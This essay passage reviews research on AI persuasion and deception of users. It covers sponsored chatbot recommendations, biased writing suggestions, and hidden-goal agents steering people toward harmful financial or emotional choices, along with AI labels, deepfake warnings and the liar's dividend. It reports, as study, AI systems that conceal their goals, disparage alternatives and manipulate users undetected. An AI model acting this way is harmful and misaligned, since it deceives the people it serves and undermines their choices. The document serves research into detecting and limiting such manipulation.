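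This kind of steering leaves evidence on the screen, unlike the missing posts in a feed. The reader can see all five descriptions and could notice that one is much longer and has no caveats. The concealed chatbots left less evidence. The difference in length fell from 67 words to 29, and the difference in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8. The difference in caveats fell less, from 55 points to 38.

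Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by disparaging the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. Participants chose a sponsored book more often in conversations where caveats and flat descriptions were concentrated more heavily on the alternatives, while the amount of praise made no detectable difference.

That does not show that praise has little effect, because nearly every conversation contained it, leaving few without it for comparison. The models also chose their tactics during the conversation, so whether a reader already liked the sponsored book may have affected how the model described it. To separate the effects, researchers would have to tell some models only to praise and others only to undersell.

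### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

An assistant can influence people who have not asked for advice. Many email programs and word processors suggest the next few words while someone types, and those words can favour one side of an argument.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

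People who saw one-sided suggestions were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for that side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had seen suggestions favourable to social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. Few let the model write for them. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

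Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers ran two larger experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, and published them in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. The opinions of those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favoured than the opinions of people who wrote unaided.

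The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions. If that was also true here, the group that accepted nothing included a larger share of opponents of testing than the full sample, which makes its shift towards the model's view more striking.

A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so new information alone cannot explain the shift. Writing alongside the model may add to the effect. But people read the list once, while the suggestions kept appearing during writing, so repetition could explain some of the difference.

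The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded everyone's opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. The views of people who saw biased suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the bias in those suggestions, while the control group's views did not.

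Most people who had seen biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci, quoted by Dolan, wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the suggestions as people write in order to work. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the new opinions may have faded within days or become stronger with regular use.

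### Agreement that looks like balance

People are less likely to notice bias that favours their own side. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants whose opinion the model supported said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted. The model was designed to be about equally one-sided in both cases, so participants were partly judging it by whether they agreed with it.

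The researchers asked people only at the end what they had thought about social media before the task, so the suggestions affected some of the answers. This weakens the comparison, but the effect was small and is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

People who shared the model's opinion were the least likely to see its bias but the most likely to say that it had influenced them. About 34% of them said that the model had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't share its opinion. People can therefore notice that an assistant has influenced them without noticing that it is biased. Someone may credit the assistant with a good argument for their side and not ask whether it would have argued the other side equally well.

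An assistant could produce this effect by accident, simply by being agreeable, or on purpose, to serve a hidden goal. In their experiment, Sabour and colleagues gave one AI agent a list of psychological tactics and let it choose among them. In conversations about personal problems, 46% of its responses used a tactic the researchers call pleasure induction, and only 5% tried to make the user feel guilty. Responses that fitted none of the listed tactics mostly offered reassurance and reinforced what the user already thought. A user is unlikely to suspect such replies, because a kind and honest adviser might write them too.

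### Advice against the user's interests

In most of the studies above, the steering did participants no obvious harm, since the sponsored books were as good on average as the others. Sabour and colleagues tested agents whose hidden goal was bad for the user. They gave 233 participants imaginary problems about either money or emotions. Each problem had one best solution and three harmful ones, such as buying more than needed or blaming oneself for a conflict.

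Participants rated a set of solutions before and after talking to one of three agents. The first had instructions to help them. The second had a hidden goal of moving them towards a harmful solution, and the third had the same kind of goal and a list of tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful solution in 42% of cases after talking to the agent with only a hidden goal, compared with 13% for the helpful agent. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 61% of cases with the hidden-goal agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent in these scenarios, 28% in its results and 36% in its summary, but the gap is large either way. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, so an operator may not need knowledge of psychology to steer people this way. However, the problems were imaginary, so a bad choice had no real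 consequences for participants, and they may be more careful with their own money.

Nobody asked these participants whether the agent had an ulterior motive, so those who mentioned one in their comments had noticed it on their own.

| Scenario | Helpful agent | Agent with hidden goal | Agent with hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

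Unlike the bookshop experiment, this one included an honest assistant, and almost nobody accused it, so most of the suspicions in the financial scenarios were probably genuine detections. In the emotional scenarios, the differences between the agents could be due to chance. Each group had only about 40 people, so 13.2% and 28.9% are roughly five and eleven people.

Most participants called the manipulative agents helpful. Sabour and colleagues describe the rates as comparable to those for the helpful agent and conclude that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, however, 78.9% of users called the agent with tactics helpful, compared with 97.5% for the helpful agent. Some of those users may therefore have sensed that something was wrong without saying what.

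### When people don't report an influence

All these studies infer what people noticed from what they said, and that inference is often unreliable. The bookshop experiment shows this most clearly. In one condition, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books and saw "Sponsored" labels on those books, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias in the recommendations. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion does not count as bias. In either case, people who answered "no" may still have been aware of the promotion.

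Question wording causes a similar problem in the writing experiments. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", so a writer who found them all sensible but one-sided could not answer accurately.

People who deny that an assistant influenced them may be right. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, favourable suggestions raised the share of people who called social media good from 35% to 45%. That average shift could come from as few as one person in ten changing their answer, and it doesn't identify who changed. The other nine would be correct to say that the model had not changed their minds on that question.

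The openly pushing chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 points over the chatbot that only changed the order, so it must have changed the choices of at least 34 people in every 100. Only 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if all 22 were among those whose choices changed, at least 12 others were steered and reported nothing. The actual number is probably higher than 12, since people who notice a sales pitch are presumably more likely to resist it.

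The same calculation cannot show that the concealed chatbot steered anyone undetected. The chatbot changed at least 14 choices in every 100, and about 15 people in 100 reported bias, so everyone it steered could be among those who reported bias. That would be a strange coincidence, but the figures don't rule it out, so the evidence for undetected steering is strongest for the chatbot whose steering was least concealed.

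Interviews give a better idea of what people notice while they write. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then immediately showed each person a replay of their session and asked what they had been thinking. The researchers conclude that writers did not notice the assistant's influence and felt in full control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion.

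Some of the interviews are less clear-cut. One writer remarked on how positive the suggestions were and thought the assistant had an agenda. Another recognized having moved away from a neutral position and was "fine with it". A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted one criticism after another because the suggestions "weren't wrong". The replay may have prompted some of these observations, so they don't prove that the writers noticed the bias at the time.

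The third writer's reasoning would be hard to correct even if the writer were fully aware of the bias. The writer checked that each suggestion was true but did not check the selection as a whole. Bhat and colleagues found that writers often began to judge a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own ideas. They asked themselves whether they agreed with it, not what they would have written without it.

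A better experiment would give some participants an assistant with no hidden goal and ask everyone the same specific question, such as whether the assistant had tried to sell them a particular book. It would also pay people for correct answers, to discourage them from keeping quiet out of politeness or indifference. Researchers could then calculate a hit rate and a false alarm rate for steering, as they already do for fake photographs.

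## Whether knowing about the influence protects people

The case for labelling AI content assumes that people who recognise such content will discount it, and that discounting it removes its effect on what they believe. The experiments on hidden steering give some reason to doubt this, since warnings about biased writing suggestions and sponsored books did little to reduce their influence.

Whether knowing about the influence protects people also depends on what they know. A voter may know that a machine wrote a leaflet, that whoever runs the machine wants her vote, or that the leaflet is false. If she knows only that a machine wrote it, she has little reason to reject its accurate account of a tax proposal. But if she learns that a video of a candidate admitting to a bribe is fake, she may lose her only reason to believe the bribe happened.

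### How persuasive chatbots are

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led two large sets of experiments on persuasion by chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 language models with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. On average, these conversations moved opinions 9.4 points compared with a control group.

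A model's size mattered less than how its developers had trained and instructed it. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times more computing power adds about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5. They also trained a program to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

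The most effective of eight sets of instructions had the model offer facts and evidence. These instructions moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model could use any method of persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the participant's views and background added less than one point.

The extra facts were often wrong. Across all the conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to concentrate on facts. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model told to make information up made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

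In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, the best of whom could win up to £1,000. In three of the four experiments, participants exchanged messages about a British policy with either a model or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
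|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected members of the public | Top tenth or so of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 earlier conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

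The AI's main advantage was probably how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

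These experiments provide little evidence on whether knowing about the AI would have protected participants. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers told participants on the consent form that they might talk with an AI model. In 2026, the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, and did not ask them to guess.

### Labels that say AI is involved

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) directly tested the effect of telling people that content is AI-generated. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK discussed a policy with a chatbot that used the fact-heavy instructions from Hackenburg's earlier work. Some saw no label, while others saw a card before the chat, which said that the content was AI-generated, and a banner throughout the chat.

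Opinions moved 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, so failing to notice it doesn't explain the result. But the label added no new information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, labelled or not, said they had been talking to an AI.

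An AI can therefore persuade people even when they recognise it as an AI. The experiment does not show whether recognition weakens the effect a little, because it had no group who thought they were talking to a person.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Most of those who saw a label believed it.

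The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Those with the AI label moved it about one point less than those with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the data are also compatible with a reduction of almost three points, which would be a sizeable part of the effect. Among older participants, the AI label reduced persuasion by about three points compared with the human label.

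The wording of the label may also have mattered, because "expert AI model" sounds more like a recommendation than a warning. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so participants who took the arguments seriously were not making an obvious mistake.

Earlier evidence was mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when the same arguments were labelled as human-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not necessarily match how much it changes their views.

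Labels on images have a clearer effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A drop of 0.25 standard deviations would move a person of average belief to about the 40th percentile.

Learning that AI made a picture gives people more reason to doubt it than learning that AI wrote an argument. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera recorded it there, so learning that a model generated it removes its value as evidence. But a reader can assess an argument for better flood defences without knowing who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues explain their result similarly, suggesting that logical, fact-based messages are credible whatever their source.

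That explanation is incomplete, because most arguments also contain facts that the reader has to take on trust. If a chatbot says that flooding cost a town £40 million last year, she can follow the reasoning without being able to check the number. She would have to discount the number if she thought the chatbot unreliable, but she learns from the label only that it is a chatbot.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

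A third group in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw the same AI label plus the chatbot's instructions. The card listed the position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and its instruction to conceal its goal. Opinions in this group moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two groups.

These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, but were not significantly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties against it. These results fit the idea that people resist persuasion when they recognise it, but the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they cannot show that the reactions caused the change.

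The experiment doesn't show which line on the card made the difference. The card disclosed an order to hide the goal, which is itself a reason for distrust, and an honest campaign would have no such order to disclose. The estimate that the card removed half of the persuasion is also approximate. Every participant talked to a persuasive chatbot, so some of the remaining 6.3 points may come from answering the same questions twice. If so, the card removed more than half of the persuasion.

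### Knowing that deepfakes exist

Many people have heard of deepfakes but don't know whether a particular video is one. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), a report from Utah Valley University, found that this general awareness was of little use. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional federal housing proposal, chosen to avoid strong feelings. They then showed each person one video for or against it, either real or a deepfake, and asked again.

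The researchers told participants that the video might be fake only after measuring their opinions. Of those who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% then identified it as fake and 58.7% thought it was real. The share who identified it ranged from 15% to 19% among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Kaye Banner, quoted in KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026), said that people had done significantly better in the university's study two years earlier.

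The report does not give a false alarm rate, but its other figures allow an estimate. Across the real and deepfake videos, 19.3% of answers were "deepfake". If half the participants saw each kind, about 22% of those who watched a real video called it fake. On that estimate, people were slightly more likely to suspect a real video than a deepfake, so they did worse than the 16.4% detection rate alone suggests.

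Participants who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes judged their video correctly 40.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who said they were not at all familiar. These figures combine real and fake videos, so always answering "real" would score about 50%. They show no benefit from familiarity, but the two groups could still differ in how readily they answer "fake".

Among people who watched a deepfake and felt very or extremely confident, 58% were wrong and 16% were right, almost exactly the figures for everyone who watched one. At least for that combined group, this doesn't support the report's claim that the most confident viewers were the most likely to be wrong.

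Amacher and colleagues found no significant difference between deepfakes and real videos in how much opinions changed, and concluded that the two are equally effective. Their measure is a weak basis for that conclusion because it used the absolute size of each change, so a viewer whom a favourable video turned against the proposal counted the same as one it won over. The report describes no group that watched nothing, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from the videos. The result also doesn't test whether knowing about the influence protects people, because participants gave their opinions before anyone mentioned deepfakes.

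### Knowing that a particular video is fake

To test whether knowing about a fake protects viewers, researchers need to tell them about it first. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake in which an invented local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. Some viewers first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine covers the confession.

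In the second of their three experiments, 86.5% of unwarned viewers judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% of those who had read the specific warning and 10.4% of the control group. The warning therefore removed about half of the effect. The result was similar in the third experiment, which featured a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, where the share fell from 87.5% to 56%. The groups were small, at 34 to 60 people, but the pattern is consistent.

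Some viewers had not believed the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who agreed the video was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still relied on it to find Carter guilty. This is the most direct evidence that a video can still influence people who believe it is fake.

The study is less decisive for two reasons. First, the researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" answers together, so some of the 52 may have been unsure, and an unsure viewer can reasonably give the confession some weight. Second, Carter is fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky note that film audiences call a character guilty even though they know the film is invented. That comparison also weakens their result, because participants may have been describing what happens in Carter's story rather than what they would conclude about a real official.

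Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave people more information. Their 1,250 participants read four statements about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. A warning lowered their ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed higher than among people who had seen no video. The warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so some remaining suspicion was not unreasonable.

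Feelings about a person may be harder to correct than beliefs. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in two countries in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe that deepfakes of politicians were real. They did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the ill feeling faded within a week.

### Why an effect can survive the warning

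False information often continues to shape people's judgments after they have received a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One possible reason is that people remember a claim longer than they remember its source. For example, a man may remember in October hearing that a councillor took a bribe but forget that the claim came from a video labelled fake in June.

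Forgetting cannot explain the results for John Carter, because viewers judged him straight after the video and many still said that it was fake. They may have relied on the confession because they had no other account of what happened. They learned from the warning that the video was fabricated, but not whether Carter had taken the money. The evidence supported the answer "impossible to say", but a vivid confession is easier to base a judgment on.

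Many viewers also seem to have relied more on what they saw than on the warning. Of the 52 who thought the first video was fake, 32 mentioned something they had seen in it, such as a visual defect, and only 22 mentioned the warning. People who treat a warning as one opinion among several will not reject everything it covers.

People may also think that a warning is meant for somebody else. The third-person effect is the tendency to believe that persuasion works on others more than on oneself. It would be consistent with some writers' denials that biased suggestions had influenced them, but the labelling and deepfake experiments described here do not separate it from other explanations.

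### True arguments and false ones

Persuasion doesn't always wrong the person persuaded. If a chatbot gives a woman accurate information about a pension reform and she changes her mind, she has no reason to want protection from that influence. Researchers have used conversations with AI to talk people both out of and into conspiracy theories.

A disclosure that halves persuasion does not distinguish accurate chatbots from dishonest ones. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies, and the disclosure card did not identify which of the chatbot's claims were true. A health agency with an accurate chatbot might lose as much influence as a campaign with a dishonest one. People need a way to reject false claims and keep true ones, but knowing the speaker's purpose gives them only a general reason to be careful.

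Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were almost entirely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones.

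Checking the AI's claims during the conversation would be difficult. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Checking every claim at a minute each would take more than twice that long. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 experiments, about 30% of some 22 claims were inaccurate, so a typical participant saw six or seven inaccurate claims.

### Effects outside the laboratory

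These effects may well not carry over to ordinary life, because the researchers paid participants and required them to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Outside a survey, a voter can ignore the chatbot or close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) call this a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the ones people are least willing to sit through.

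The choice of topics also made persuasion easier. Gallegos and her colleagues deliberately picked policies on which few people had firm views, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used topics on which opinions had already proved easy to shift. A chatbot that moves opinion on payments to student athletes by ten points may have far less effect on a committed voter's choice of party.

Most of the change also disappears. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

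Deepfakes may not be unusually dangerous either. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the political scientist Christopher Lucas argues that they should be compared with other forms of disinformation. If a false headline deceives as many people as a fake video, the video adds less to the problem than its realism suggests. But deepfakes can still do harm even if they are no more deceptive than other fake news, and video generators have improved since that research.

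KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports two deepfakes of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, one of them posted by the Senate Republicans' official X account. That one shows a fake Talarico reading old tweets aloud. If he wrote the tweets, viewers could reasonably hold them against him even if they knew the video was fake. The posts show that campaigns consider deepfakes worth making, but not that the videos changed any votes.

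How often people encounter AI persuasion may matter more than how strong each encounter is. An effect of 1.9 points several months after one 15-minute conversation is small, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some of them discuss politics. Repeated conversations might renew the effect each time it fades, or people might grow used to the arguments and stop responding. Experiments so far have mostly measured single conversations, so we don't know which is more likely.

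## When people stop believing genuine evidence

Warnings and labels meant to stop people believing things they shouldn't can also stop them believing genuine evidence. In a detection experiment, this error is a false alarm, and the participant loses a point. Outside the laboratory, it can damage a truthful witness's credibility or help an official deny what a camera recorded.

When researchers ask people to look for fakes, they often mistake real material for fake. Pavão's participants judged 44% of the real photographs to be fake.

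### What warnings and lessons change

A general warning that fakes exist, with no guidance on how to recognise them, can make people more likely to call any item fake without making them better at telling fakes from genuine items. They then correctly identify more fakes but also reject more genuine items, and their d', a measure of how well they distinguish the two, doesn't change.

A hypothetical viewer with a d' of 0.5 calls 31% of fabricated items and 16% of genuine ones fake. After a warning, she calls 50% of the fabricated items and 31% of the genuine ones fake, but her d' is still 0.5. Among 1,000 items, 100 of them fabricated, she now catches 19 more fakes and rejects 135 more genuine items. A researcher who tested her only on fakes would conclude that the warning had worked.

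The warning that Lewis and colleagues gave viewers similarly made them suspicious of genuine videos as well as the deepfake. A study cited in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that people also doubt news headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines are true or a person wrote them, because they assume that AI did all the work.

Experiments can easily miss this harm. If every AI image in a test comes with a false claim and every real photograph with a true one, a participant who disbelieves anything with an AI label will seem very good at telling true claims from false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels, avoids this problem by pairing both kinds of image with both true and false claims. It also includes a group that sees wrongly labelled posts.

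More specific help can work better. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) randomly gave people tips on spotting AI images, general media literacy tips, or no tips. As the title says, the specific tips improved discernment, which usually means how well people separate true items from false ones. But such tips, like other training of this kind, can go out of date.

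### The liar's dividend

Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by calling genuine evidence fake when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes their theory that false claims of fakery become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes are. If they are right, teaching the public about deepfakes also helps liars discredit genuine evidence.

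In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal involving one of four politicians no longer active: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. The scandals were offensive or embarrassing remarks, largely about race, ethnicity, gender and identity. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript.

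In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a false claim of misinformation that the researchers had written for him. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* gives the wording of the two versions. In one, he said that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the other, he accused his opponents of saying anything to hurt him and appealed to his supporters.

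The supplement to *The Liar's Dividend* breaks down the answers of people who read a transcript in the first experiment. Added together, they show how many people said they would support the politician:

| Politician's response | Would not support him | Neutral | Would support him |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| "You can't know what's true" | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| Blames opponents | 34% | 40% | 26% |

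Most of the drop in opposition was a shift to neutrality rather than support, which may be enough for a politician in trouble. Across the four experiments that compared the two claims with silence, the claims raised support after written reports by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was not limited to the politician's own party.

Video was harder to dismiss. In the first experiment, neither claim helped the politician when participants had seen video of the remarks. In a repeat in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to uncertainty still had no effect. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the recent elections had made people more partisan, or that more people now knew about deepfakes, since the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. The samples also came from different survey companies, which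 may explain some of the difference.

The comparison between text and video isn't exact, because the politician's claims also differed. He responded to the transcript by denying that the story was true, and to the video by alleging that it was a deepfake, which is a bolder and perhaps less believable claim.

It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on modern fakery. In the third experiment, claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Plain denials, which politicians could make long before deepfakes existed, may work almost as well.

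The claims may work partly by making people doubt that the scandal happened. In the fifth experiment, which asked about this most clearly, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remarks, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a false claim. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no such effect. A fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed his gain in support, but that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check.

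Newer evidence suggests that video offers less protection than it did. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people video of a politician in a potential scandal, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated his leadership ability higher, apparently because more of them thought the video was fake. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier studies, which compared false claims with silence. Unlike silence, an apology admits the offence, so comparing the false claim with an apology may have made the dividend look larger.

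### Genuine footage dismissed as AI

In Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army claimed that Hmedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all evidence to the contrary was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes this as the most prominent case of AI scepticism in the country. Some people said AI had generated the footage of him, while others said he had a twin or a humanoid robot had replaced him. Prominent politicians backed the story of his death, although deepfake detection did not support the claim that the footage was fake.

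The paper cites a survey by Beam Reports that included 378 people who had seen a video of Hmedti after hearing that he was dead. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and 47.4% either distrusted it or were unsure. The second figure includes people who hadn't made up their minds, so it is not a pure false alarm rate, and it doesn't show how many doubted the video because of AI. In the same survey, about a third said they had felt happy at the news of his death, which gave them a motive to believe he was dead.

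During the 2026 war with Iran, people mistook a real video from Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu for an AI-generated one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. Another version of the entry cites a March *New York Times* report that he had posted a "proof of life" video while AI was making people doubt what was real. A video does little to settle such doubts, because people who think AI faked an earlier video can say the same about a new one.

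These mistakes can have serious consequences. Schiff and colleagues mention a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, that showed him in good health. The allegation that it was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup.

### How much a recording can prove

Philosophers disagree about whether people are right to trust recordings less. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry, including genuine ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

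1. People can't witness most events or check every report, so they need sources they can simply trust. As Fallis writes in *Seeing is not believing*, video is often the next best thing to being there.
2. A video carries information about an event if seeing the video changes how probable the event is.
3. Videos used to carry a lot of information because faking them was expensive, so a video of an event seldom existed unless the event had happened.
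4. Deepfakes make it cheap to produce videos of events that never happened.
5. A video therefore raises the probability of the event by less than it used to, even if that particular video is genuine.

Fallis takes his account of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures it by comparing the probability of an event before and after a signal:

information in bits = log₂ [P(event, given the video) / P(event)]

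Suppose there is a 10% chance that a councillor took a bribe. If she did, there is a 20% chance that a video of it will appear. The table shows how much such a video proves as convincing fakes become more common.

| Chance that a video appears if there was no bribe | Probability of a bribe after seeing the video | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 69% | 2.8 bits |
| 5% | 31% | 1.6 bits |
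| 20% | 10% | 0 bits |

In the last row, a video is equally likely to appear whether or not she took the bribe, so it isn't evidence either way. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis contrasts video with sketches and spoken statements, which people have always been able to fake easily.

The viewer also has to guess which row applies. If the true chance of a fake is 0.1% but she believes it is 5% after reading alarming news stories, she will put the probability of a bribe at 31% when the evidence supports 96%. Her exaggerated fear of deepfakes benefits the councillor even if nobody has made a deepfake of the councillor. A viewer who can spot most fakes can use a higher row, because only the fakes that would fool her weaken the video as evidence.

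Overall estimates of fakery don't settle which row applies. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports digital forensics expert Hany Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. Even if he is right, a viewer needs to know how often fake videos of this kind of event come from this kind of source. Seeing many fake kitten videos, for example, gives her little evidence about whether footage of a council meeting is real.

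Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may make false positives more likely but argues that the threat to knowledge could still be negligible. The argument draws on theories of animal signalling, in which a signal can remain useful even when some animals send it dishonestly. For example, a bird that flees at every alarm call will sometimes flee for nothing and still be better off than one that ignores them all. Whether this should reassure viewers depends on how much harm a mistake would do, since a juror can tolerate fewer false alarms than a bird can.

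### Recordings that keep speakers honest

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is more concerned with how recordings affect what people are willing to say than with what a single video proves. She argues that recordings act as a backstop for testimony, partly by exposing false statements. Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up for months, but resigned within weeks after a tape showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

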